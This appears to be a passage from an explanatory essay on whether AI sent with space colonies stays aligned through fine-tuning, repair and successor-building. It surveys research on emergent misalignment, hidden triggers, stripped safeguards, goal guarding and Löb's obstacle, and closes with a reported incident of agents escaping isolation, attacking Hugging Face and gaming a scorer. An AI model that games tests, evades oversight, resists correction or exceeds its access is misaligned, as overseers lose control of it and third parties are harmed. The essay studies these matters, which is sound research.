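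Their opponents reply that a superintelligence could keep many copies of itself, have them repeatedly inspect one another's entire software, and switch off any that had changed. They add that an aligned AI that foresaw the gradual drift would want to stop it by redesigning its hardware, changing its plans or, as a last resort, shutting itself down. The critics answer that this assumes the AI will still be aligned when it has to act, which is the point in dispute.

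*deconfusing ai and evolution*, a later forum post, describes a related problem. If a controller corrects an AI's errors, something must correct the controller's errors, and so on without end. The post also contains a possible answer, that redundancy could make the controller immutable. This is convincing for the controller's code, because three copies can check one another without a fourth, superior copy. But an immutable controller can still misjudge a situation that its designers did not foresee.

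The critics are right that bit-level correction does not extend to behaviour. Correction needs something to compare with, which for a file is the original. Two AIs that have each spent 300 years learning in different colonies will differ in billions of places, nearly all of them harmless, and a checksum cannot pick out the few differences that matter. But the critics have not shown that drift is inevitable. A colony can check its AI's behaviour by restarting the original and asking what it would have done, although this check is only as reliable as the original's judgement.

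### Flaws in the original

A checksum confirms that a colony has received what the founders sent, but it can't detect a flaw that the AI already had at departure. Majority voting among copies doesn't help if they all have that flaw. Replacing the AI with a fresh copy of the original removes any later drift but not the original flaw.

In a comment on *AGI and Lock-In*, the computer engineer Wei Dai imagined a civilisation that wants to create as much pleasure as possible and has a design for matter that produces it efficiently. One of its AIs finds what looks like a convincing argument for a design twice as good, but the argument exploits a weakness in the AI's reasoning, and the new design produces something else. Every other AI in the civilisation has the same weakness, so they all approve the design, even though no data has been corrupted and nobody's stated values have changed.

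Finnveden broadly agreed that this could happen to a civilisation that keeps thinking about its values, but replied that the civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many conditions and have many people and AIs review each argument. His best guess was that a competent civilisation that cared about being correct would usually succeed, because it is hard to stay wrong for ever with unlimited time and an open mind. He was more pessimistic about civilisations attached to their current views. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could design a filter to block all the arguments that might exploit such a weakness.

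A flaw shared by every copy might not appear in every colony at once. One colony's AI might encounter the argument that triggers a fatal failure in its first century, while another's might never encounter it. If the first colony to fail managed to send a warning, others might receive it in time, and because their AIs were identical, they would know where to look for the flaw. They would then have to choose between keeping an AI they knew to be flawed and modifying it.

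## Modifying an inherited AI

Settlers who decide to change their AI will probably modify the existing model rather than train a new one. They can do this by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. Developers already fine-tune large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, routinely. They first pretrain a model on an enormous amount of text, then teach it in post-training to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who has the finished model can then fine-tune it for a particular job with a few thousand examples.

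A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, called weights, and uses the same weights for many subjects. Fine-tuning adjusts these weights until the model gives answers like those in the training examples, so it may also change the model's answers on other subjects. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that even harmless training data could make a model more likely to comply with dangerous requests. Later experiments found a more worrying effect: training a model on examples of one narrow fault can change its behavior across a wide range of subjects.

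### Broad effects of narrow training

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code containing a security hole that the answer didn't mention. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, but its behavior also changed outside programming. When the researchers asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned. In some it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and in one it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who had had enough of their husband. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers. When the researchers fine-tuned the later GPT-4.1 in the same way, the rate was about 50 percent. They call this effect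 emergent misalignment.

The 20 percent figure probably overstates how often it happens. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the researchers picked the eight questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

Training on insecure code did not make the model broadly misaligned when the users in the training examples asked for such code, for instance for educational purposes. A model trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intent behind the examples. An assistant that adds a security hole to someone's program without telling them seems to mean harm, and the model may learn to be that kind of assistant.

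Other researchers have since found patterns of activity inside models that seem to correspond to a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthens such a pattern, which then affects answers to unrelated questions. But researchers still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists rival explanations, some of which attribute the effect to the training process itself, and notes that each is based on different models and data.

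If the persona explanation is right, a colony could damage its AI's character while trying to improve one of its skills. For example, settlers might train it on three centuries of engineering records without knowing that some of the engineers had falsified their safety tests.

### Newer and larger models

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models, whose weights anyone can download, on thirteen datasets that tend to cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. Their score is the increase in bad behaviour divided by the largest increase possible. A model that misbehaved in 20 percent of cases before fine-tuning and 60 percent afterwards would score 40/80, or 0.5.

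Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models had the lowest averages, which is encouraging, but Qwen3.8-27B may have changed so little because of the training method. The experiment used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, and in Qwen3.8-27B the add-on did not reach large parts of the model. The other new model, Gemma-4-31B, averaged only 0.079 but scored 0.425 on deception.

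For twelve of the thirteen datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same questions with good answers. These comparison models showed almost no increase in misalignment. Settlers who trained an inherited AI on clean data would therefore run little risk of this particular failure, at least with models like these.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve open models on insecure code, twice each, and only two became misaligned both times. Both had more than 200 billion weights, and across all twelve, larger models tended to be more misaligned. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion weights, so the two results are compatible. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. Extending these trends to a superintelligence would be rash, especially since the results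 for the newest models suggest the opposite.

Stopping training early may avoid the problem. In five of the seven runs that went wrong, the model had reached at least 90 percent of the skill before it became misaligned. Betley and colleagues, who followed a smaller model through its training, had doubted that stopping early would work. Settlers could use this method only if they had a test that detected when misalignment began.

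### Repairs that hide the damage

Settlers who found that a modification had harmed their AI would probably try to train the harm away. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) initially found that a few good examples erased misalignment, but most of this effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad examples. With the lengths matched, training could repeatedly misalign and realign the models, so both the damage and the repair seem to have been fairly shallow.

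A repair can also leave misalignment that ordinary tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversation. Even when the mixture was 90 percent insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. But when the researchers told it to format its answers as Python code, the resemblance to the training data raised the rate to 25 percent. With the same formatting, the rate was still 22 percent for a model whose training mixture contained only 20 percent insecure code.

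Training the model on good examples after the bad ones did not solve this either. After as many as 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless conversations, the model could pass the usual tests and still give misaligned answers to prompts with hints of code. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model's answers were harmless when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

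They also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this case. This is meant to stop the model from learning that it is a bad character in general. Anthropic has used the method on its own models. It too left triggers for misalignment, including instructions that resembled the original one but meant the opposite. All three repairs still helped somewhat by confining the misalignment to narrower circumstances.

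A colony that repaired its AI in one of these ways might run it for a century before an unusual event provided the cue. The settlers who did the training would at least know what was in the data and could test for likely cues. Their descendants might inherit an AI that earlier generations had modified forty times, with half the records missing.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Inspecting the data before training would catch some problems but not all. Betley and colleagues told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the numbers alone, and it became misaligned, most strongly when questions had the same format as the training data. A careful inspector might have noticed that numbers such as 666 and 911 came up often.

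In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model picks up a trait from another model's data even though the data shows no sign of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and throw away any output that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers, and the student sometimes becomes fond of cats. A colony that trained its AI on data from another colony's AI might similarly import a trait that nobody could find by reading the data.

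However, the effect seems fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student model named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9 percent of the time before training and up to 50.4 percent afterwards, when the test began with the same standard introduction as the training examples. Without that introduction, the figure was only 12.9 percent. The effect also disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the model's weights instead of training a LoRA add-on. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in several OpenAI models, but OpenAI has not published how its fine-tuning service works. A colony with plenty of computing power could retrain all the weights, so subliminal learning is probably a smaller danger to it than plainly bad data.

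### Modified models already in circulation

The closest present parallel to colonies modifying the same inherited AI is the public sharing of open models. Once a company releases a model's weights, anyone can download them, change them and publish the result, and the company cannot recall the copies. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counts about 2,700 derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

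A safety test of the original AI provides little information about models derived from it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that the gap between the version that developers tested and the versions in use widens with each generation. Most of the measurements compare a model with its direct descendants, so they show that a single modification can matter but cannot show how fast the gap grows.

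Medical models are a useful case because their makers presumably wanted them to be safe. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests medical safety in Japanese, with higher scores for safer models. Qwen3-8B scored 5.60, while a medical model that other developers made from it scored 4.50. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the score fell from 6.40 to 4.85. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that several medical models were less safe than the models they came from, but that one, UltraMedical, was consistently safer. Medical training therefore does not have to make a model less safe, but developers have to take deliberate care to prevent it.

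Supervision by the original developer may help. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning made open models less safe but made OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini safer on average. Customers can modify that model only through OpenAI's own service, which appears to have built-in safeguards and runs a safety check on the result. A colony would need similar supervision on site.

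Other people deliberately remove a model's safeguards. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracks 3,471 original models modified in this way, along with 8,164 republished versions. In an earlier survey that it cites, such models complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests. These models do what the people who modified them wanted, so similar cases in colonies would be dangerous but should not count towards the failure rate.

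Developers rarely report how their models behave after other people have modified them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release. A colony's founders would have more reason to run such tests, because their AI might go through centuries of modifications they would never see.

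### Making alignment last

Founders could also try to build an AI whose alignment survives later modification. Researchers who work on open models call this tamper resistance. They aim to make removing a safeguard about as hard as training a new model.

They are far from that goal. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For every model, at least one kind made it much more likely to comply with harmful requests while largely preserving its abilities. These tests measured refusals rather than goals, but they show how easily later training can undo earlier training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) mentions research on mathematically verifiable limits for AI models, but nobody has yet demonstrated such limits on the most capable models.

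A more durable approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models remained largely ignorant of the subject through as many as 10,000 steps of later training on it, more than ten times as many as earlier defences had withstood. But they could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not very many. They expect the cost of gathering expert data to be a bigger obstacle, but that cost would hardly hinder a colony with a superintelligence.

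Removing material from the training data works for facts but apparently not for character, which is the bigger problem for alignment. Models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a fact is precise and comes from a few documents, so a developer can leave it out, whereas a tendency such as toxicity requires no precise knowledge. Founders could perhaps send an AI that did not know how to build a certain weapon, but they could not make it honest by keeping the idea of lying out of its training data.

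Adding good examples may work better than removing bad ones. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size from scratch. For some of the models, about 1 percent of the training text was synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well. The researchers gave the models thousands of questions with one aligned and one misaligned option. A model trained without the synthetic documents chose the misaligned option 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for a model trained with them. On questions the documents had not covered, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent, so the models had not simply memorised the answers.

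Much of this advantage remained after later training. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34 percent without the documents and 9 percent with them. The benefit also persisted when the researchers trained the models further on harmless data. But the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. The questions were much simpler than anything a colony's AI would face, and the models were too weak to carry out long plans. The method might protect an AI from the side effects of ordinary updates, but it has not been shown to protect one from bad data.

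Tice and colleagues also cite evidence that models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining, and that this tendency grows with model size and the amount of data. If this tendency continues in far more capable systems, it would help founders who got pretraining right, but it would also make any mistakes founders made harder for later generations to correct.

### Accepting or refusing change

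Settlers can break an AI's alignment, by accident or on purpose, if it accepts any change, but an AI that refuses every change keeps whatever flaws it had at departure. Every attempt to make alignment last faces this dilemma.

Refusal is especially worrying because people may not be able to tell whether an AI is protecting good values or bad ones. Tice and colleagues discuss goal guarding, in which a model detects that it is in training and acts as if it has the desired goals so that the training does not change its real ones. Founders who rewarded an AI for resisting modification might encourage goal guarding. The settlers' attempts to correct a flaw in the AI could then appear to succeed without fixing it.

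One compromise is for the AI to accept changes only from an authority that the founders trust. That would stop a careless technician or a small group of rebels, but not a government that made a mistake. It would also fail if rival governments each claimed the right to approve changes. The founders could keep that right for themselves, but most colonies would be too far away to wait for an answer.

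Another compromise is to fix the AI's values and let settlers change everything else. But present models evidently do not keep their values in a separate part of the system, since training a model on insecure code also affects how it talks about marriage. Even if a future AI did keep its values separate, an ontological crisis could still change how it applied them.

### An AI that judges changes to itself

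A superintelligence might escape the dilemma by predicting the effects of each proposed change and accepting only the repairs. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether current models can make such predictions. They asked more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 training datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. For each question, the forecaster estimated the probability that fine-tuning would make the failure significantly more common.

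Researchers measured how often a forecaster rated a randomly chosen harmful case as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. Leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly, and models that forecast the effects of training on themselves did worse than chance. Present models therefore seem unable to usefully predict how training will change them.

A more structured method did much better, scoring 0.80. An AI inspected the dataset and rated how strongly and how broadly it encouraged bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined these ratings with how common the failure usually was and how often the model already showed it. On a test in which half the cases were harmful, the method was right about 70 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues had fitted the formula to weaker models and tested it on stronger ones, so some of what people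 learn from weak systems carries over to better ones. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning also helps predict how aligned its answers will be afterwards.

An error rate of 30 percent would be unacceptable for a colony, but a superintelligence should be able to do far better. It could also try each change on an isolated copy of itself and compare the copy with the original. Hidden triggers would still be a problem if it could only observe the copy's behaviour, but it might be able to find them by analysing the weights.

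Other findings about present models may not apply to such an AI. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and without a goal, which is quite different from a superintelligence steadily pursuing the wrong aim. Many of the experiments used deliberately bad data and LoRA add-ons, and a colony might use neither. Its AI might not even be a neural network that people modify by fine-tuning.

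Better predictions would mainly prevent accidents. For example, the AI could warn the settlers about the falsified safety tests in their engineering records, and they would presumably clean up the data. But better predictions could not settle a disagreement about what the AI should do. The ruling faction might want an AI that served only its own members, and might insist on it even if the existing AI foresaw the consequences perfectly and explained them. The AI would then either obey and become the faction's tool, or refuse and become the colony's real ruler.

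An AI's understanding of a proposed change may not help correct its existing flaws, and can even help the AI protect them. Suppose the founders meant the AI to look after the settlers' welfare, but it learned to maximise the settlers' reported satisfaction. The settlers notice that it flatters them and propose a change that would make it more honest. The AI correctly predicts that honesty would lower their reported satisfaction, so it rejects the change.

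An AI with a smaller flaw might welcome the repair. If it wanted what was good for the settlers but was mistaken about how to achieve it, it would have good reason to let them correct the mistake. A superintelligence can therefore avoid the dilemma if its basic aims are right and the flaw lies outside the part that judges repairs. This is a much weaker requirement than having no flaws, but the founders would have to meet it before the ship left.

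The founders could also let the AI delay a change but not forbid it. The AI could require a test on an isolated copy, publish its objections and wait ten years, then obey if the settlers still wanted the change. This would prevent most accidental or hasty changes without making the founders' mistakes permanent. It would not stop settlers who still wanted a mistaken change after ten years, and it would work only if the AI then gave up its objections.

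## Building a stronger AI with the help of an aligned one

Retraining has limits, and a colony that wants a much more capable AI may have to build a new system. If the founders had solved alignment for the AI they sent, the settlers would have the founders' tests, a record of their method and an aligned AI to help. How far this lowers the failure rate depends on how much of the founders' solution still works for an AI stronger than any they built.

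### What the founders' solution covers

Alignment methods carry over best when the new AI resembles the old one. A ship can carry the complete recipe, including the training data, the code and notes on every failed run. If the settlers repeat it with more computing power, they will probably get something close to the founders' result. If they switch to a design that learns differently, parts of the recipe may no longer apply. For example, a tool that finds a neural network's goals in its weights won't work on a system without weights.

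Tests carry over less well. The founders might have asked their AI to design a mine and had engineers check the design for hidden dangers. Once a new AI produces designs that neither the settlers nor their old AI can understand, nobody can check them. The settlers also no longer have a tester as capable as the system it tests.

Settlers may also have a sound method but not follow all of it. Perhaps the founders ran each new AI on isolated hardware for fifty years before they relied on it. A colony with an impatient government might cut that to five years, or drop a safeguard because nobody remembers what it was for.

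Settlers who wanted an AI with other values could reuse only part of the founders' solution. The general part, such as how to make an AI pursue whatever its makers specify, would still apply. The settlers would have to redo whatever depended on what the founders wanted, including perhaps thousands of rulings on hard cases. The old AI might not help if it thought the new values were bad.

If the old AI is willing to help, it could fill many of these gaps by devising harder tests, explaining why a safeguard matters and adapting the methods to a new design. But it would have to judge a system more capable than itself.

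### Trusting a smarter successor

Judging a more capable system is not hopeless. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not predict its moves, or they could have played as well themselves. They could still be confident that it would try to win. *Vingean reflection*, an introduction to this kind of reasoning, takes its title from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares state the principle behind it. An agent can reason about a smarter successor only in the abstract, since working out its every move would take equal intelligence. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both worked on the theory of alignment.)

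One abstract reason to trust a successor would be that it always follows a safe rule. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this idea by imagining a sequence of agents, each of which builds the next only if it can prove that doing so will achieve their shared goal. They called these tiling agents because the same property should repeat from one agent to the next, like tiles.

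Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give a version that is easier to follow. Their agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component proposes another action, along with a proof that it is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action only if the proof is valid. All the proofs use one formal system, called *T* here, whose axioms and rules let a computer check each proof line by line.

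Suppose the component proposes switching on a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system *T*, but is much better at finding proofs. An action is "safe" here if it is at least as good as the default. The agent can't list what the successor will do, but it can read the successor's code and try to reason as follows.

1. If the successor departs from the default, it will have a proof in *T* that its action is safe.
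2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. Therefore whatever the successor does will be safe.

The problem is line 2, which the agent has to prove in *T*. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this. The agent's human designers believed line 2 when they decided to rely on *T*, but they did not have to prove it in *T*.

Löb's theorem applies to any statement *P* and any system *T* strong enough to reason about its own proofs. If *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* also proves *P*. So unless *T* can prove *P*, it can't prove that its own proofs of *P* would be correct.

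The argument for the theorem starts from the assumption that *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*". Logicians then use a standard method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves to write a sentence *S* equivalent to "if *T* proves *S*, then *P*".

1. Suppose that *T* proves *S*. Checking a proof is mechanical, so *T* can also prove that it proves *S*.
2. Since *S* amounts to "if *T* proves *S*, then *P*", *T* can combine these two results and prove *P*.
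3. *T* can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *T* proves *P*".
4. Together with the starting assumption, this gives "if *T* proves *S*, then *P*".
5. That sentence is equivalent to *S*, so *T* has now proved *S*.
6. *T* can therefore prove that it proves *S*, and by step 4 it proves *P*.

Let *P* be "it is safe to let the air out of the habitat". Suppose *T* could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if *T* proves it. Then it could prove this for *P*, and by Löb's theorem it would also prove *P* itself, that letting the air out is safe. It would prove that 0 = 1 in the same way. An agent that trusted its own system this completely could therefore justify anything. Without that trust, an agent cannot use this argument to approve its successor, even if the successor is an obviously harmless rewrite. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this second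 difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

The same obstacle arises outside set theory. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives it from ordinary assumptions about knowledge, such as that an agent knows the consequences of what it knows, and knows that it knows them. Most models of rational agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy make such assumptions, which become inconsistent once the agent can form sentences about itself. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem.

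Fallenstein and Soares also use what they call the procrastination paradox to show why too much trust in a successor is dangerous. An agent wants someone to press a button, but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or find a good argument that the button will get pressed later, so there is no harm in waiting. It reasons the same way at every later moment, so nobody ever presses the button. An agent that uses standard set theory can't justify waiting in this way, so it presses the button.

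### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest way around the problem is to let each agent use a slightly stronger system than its successor. If *T*<sub>0</sub> is an ordinary system, then *T*<sub>1</sub> is *T*<sub>0</sub> plus the assumption that whatever *T*<sub>0</sub> proves is true, *T*<sub>2</sub> adds the same assumption about *T*<sub>1</sub>, and so on. An agent using *T*<sub>7</sub> can trust a successor that uses *T*<sub>6</sub>, because *T*<sub>7</sub> assumes that whatever *T*<sub>6</sub> proves is true, and no system has to assume this about itself. But as Fallenstein and Soares point out, this agent's line can be rewritten only seven times before it reaches *T*<sub>0</sub>. Founders could start at *T*<sub>1000</sub> and allow a thousand upgrades, but they would have to fix the number in advance, and each AI would reason in a weaker system than its maker while being more capable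 in every other way.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a better result, an endless sequence of systems in which each one trusts the next. This allows unlimited rewrites, but the trust covers only certain statements. If the world is computable, it covers "at no time does the AI destroy the world", which somebody could check moment by moment. It doesn't cover claims that something will eventually happen, the kind that led to the procrastination paradox.

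Another approach is to let the stronger AI think but not act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) observes that a theorem-proving assistant is much easier to trust than an independent agent, because the agent using it can consider its conclusions one at a time and doesn't have to approve in advance every judgement it might make. A colony could leave its old AI in charge and have it consult the new one. But the formal argument assumes that the assistant offers only proofs. Settlers would want advice on medicine and politics, where a clever adviser could mislead them with claims they couldn't check.

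Other researchers have replaced proof with probability. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues construct a reasoner that gives probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet proved and revises them each day as it thinks longer. They prove that it comes to trust its future self. If it expects to learn tomorrow that a number is high, it raises its estimate today. If it knows that its future self will be confident of a claim, it becomes confident too. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, adds that the theorem gives the reasoner only limited-precision access to its future beliefs.

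These theorems still fall some way short of what a colony needs. They concern the beliefs of a future self that is the same program after more thought. A successor with a new design could be right about every mathematical claim and still have the wrong goal.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) consider trust in decisions rather than beliefs. They say one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. They start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and sketch proofs that certain agents have no reason to rewrite themselves. The easiest proof is for an agent that chooses all its future actions in one enormous calculation. They find this unsatisfying because such an agent never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee.

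Their more realistic theorem covers an agent that makes each choice when it comes up, but it needs strong assumptions. Each modification can change only one choice and cannot lead to further modifications. Outcomes can depend on what the agent does but not on how it thinks. Before the agent knows what its future choice will be, it must also either know exactly how good that choice is or overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found the move. The follow-up notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relax this last assumption. If the agent's estimate is slightly too low, it might see a slight advantage in rewriting itself, no larger than the error in the estimate. Learning would have to drive that error to zero to rule this out.

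A colony that replaced its AI with a new design would immediately break the first assumption. Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox also reappeared, in almost the same form, in a probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and colleagues had designed to escape the Löbian obstacle. Demski and colleagues hope that later theorems will also describe when people can justifiably trust an AI, but they say the work is still far from offering significant practical advice.

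### What Löb's theorem does not show

Löb's theorem blocks one general argument for trusting aligned successors, but it doesn't show that they are impossible or even unlikely. An agent can still prove particular facts about a particular successor. Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that self-modifying programs should have to attach a proof to each change, so that chosen properties survive however often the program changes. Settlers might use this to guarantee that a new AI's software never sends a command to the colony's reactor without a valid key. To guarantee that the AI cares about the settlers, somebody would first have to express what that means as a formula.

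Trusting a reasoner doesn't require a proof either. Someone who sleeps on a problem relies on their judgement the next day without first proving that human reasoning is consistent. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that AI began to succeed when researchers moved from logic to statistical learning, and MIRI concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about Demski's research programme, one commenter thinks the obstacle matters for an AI that improves itself to superintelligence. For less ambitious projects, the commenter would rather avoid it by keeping part of the learning process fixed.

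Defenders of the formal work reply that ordinary judgement may be good enough for a handful of changes, but that when a billion changes are made in a row, each one has to be almost certainly right. They know of no way to be that certain except formal proof.

### A thousand generations

Suppose a colony's AI designs a successor, which designs another, and so on, and each generation keeps its predecessor's alignment with probability 0.999. The chance that alignment has survived is 99 percent after ten generations and 90 percent after a hundred. After a thousand it is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 percent, so alignment has probably been lost even though the risk at each step was only 0.1 percent.

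After twenty generations, 98 percent of the AI lines would still be aligned. Few colonies may get that far, because AI could run into physical limits first.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same in every generation. If alignment carries over, each generation might be better than the last at aligning the next. If the failure rate started at one in a thousand and halved each time, the total risk would never exceed 0.2 percent, however many generations followed. This is the best case for building a stronger AI with an aligned one's help. But each successor is also harder to understand, and if that difficulty grows faster than the AI's skill, the risk rises.

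Suppose the old AI checks each successor before deployment, catches 99 percent of the misaligned ones, and tries again whenever it finds a fault. Then only about one generation in 100,000 goes wrong unnoticed, and 99 percent of lines survive a thousand generations, compared with 37 percent without checks. If the checks caught only 90 percent of misaligned successors, about 90 percent of lines would still survive.

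These figures hold only if the checker can detect the flaw. Suppose one misaligned successor in ten has a flaw that comes from a blind spot in the AI that designed it. If the same AI does the checking, it will miss that flaw every time. The chance of surviving a thousand generations then can't exceed about 90 percent, even if the check catches everything else. A checker with a different origin would help more than a second inspection by the same AI. The colony could bring two aligned AIs, built by different teams using different methods, and have each check the other's designs.

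The size of each step matters too. A single big jump in capability produces an AI far more capable than the one checking it. Ten small steps keep that gap narrow, but alignment could fail at any of them. If the big jump has a 1 percent chance of failing and each small step has a 0.01 percent chance, the small steps together are about ten times safer. They are safer only if the risk at each step is below about 0.1 percent.

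Repair, unlike checking, happens after the failure. If a misaligned line has a 1 percent chance of returning to alignment in each generation, then in the long run about 91 percent of lines will be aligned at any given moment. But 63 percent of lines will have been misaligned at some point in their first thousand generations, and one such period is enough for a misaligned superintelligence to have appeared somewhere. A misaligned superintelligence would also have strong reason to prevent its own repair, so even 1 percent may be far too high.

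### Whether an AI would build a successor

An AI might decline to start the chain. Salib thinks that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. In his example, an AI that makes paper clips builds another that collects steel, and the steel collector takes its hardware. He uses words such as "fear" loosely. His argument requires only that an AI which plans towards a goal acts as if it had such attitudes.

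Salib bases his forecast on the order in which AIs gain three abilities: improving themselves, recognizing that an improved AI could be a threat, and aligning the improved AI. An AI that can improve itself before it can recognize the threat will go ahead unaware of the danger, while one that recognizes the threat but can't yet align a successor will wait. Salib thinks waiting is much more likely, because improving an AI takes expertise at the frontier of machine learning, whereas roughly human intelligence seems to be enough to recognize the danger. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach about human level, at least if the AIs get to decide. No such pause has happened so far, but people still decide when to train the next model, so this is weak evidence against his forecast.

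Salib considers whether an AI could escape the problem by modifying itself instead of building a separate successor. Readers had suggested that it might check each small change and restore a backup if its goals began to shift. Salib replied that an AI whose goals had already shifted would want to keep the new ones. It would have to notice the change just before it happened, which would probably require a thorough understanding of its own workings.

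Other readers objected that the caution Salib describes would hold back aligned AIs but not misaligned ones. An AI with a simple goal, such as making paper clips, might find it easier to verify that a successor shares its goal than an AI that cares about everything people care about would. Some doubted that a goal's simplicity makes much difference. Another objection was that an AI facing deletion or a dangerous rival could reasonably gamble on an imperfect successor, since it would otherwise lose everything. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, says, contrary to Salib, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. It adds that they might not change themselves in ways people would like.

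For colonies, Salib's argument is most convincing when the inherited AI is clever enough to see the danger of building a stronger AI but not to remove it. His argument therefore suggests a delay, possibly a long one, rather than a permanent stop. The delay also wouldn't help the settlers if the AI were already misaligned and waiting until it could pass on its own goals.

### What present AI can and cannot do

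Developers already use existing AI models to write and grade training examples for new ones. A commercial AI trained a small language model after a single prompt from Conitzer, and in *Alignment Forecasting*, an AI's ratings of training data helped predict which datasets would cause harm. A colony's adviser would do this kind of work as part of its job, but in both cases people chose the problem and judged the answer.

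An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is a better guide to how far a developer's experience carries over to newer systems. OpenAI had been training language models for about eight years when it tested tens of thousands of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that roughly 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate and about 700 went on to attack the AI platform Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that they could fool the scorer. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway.

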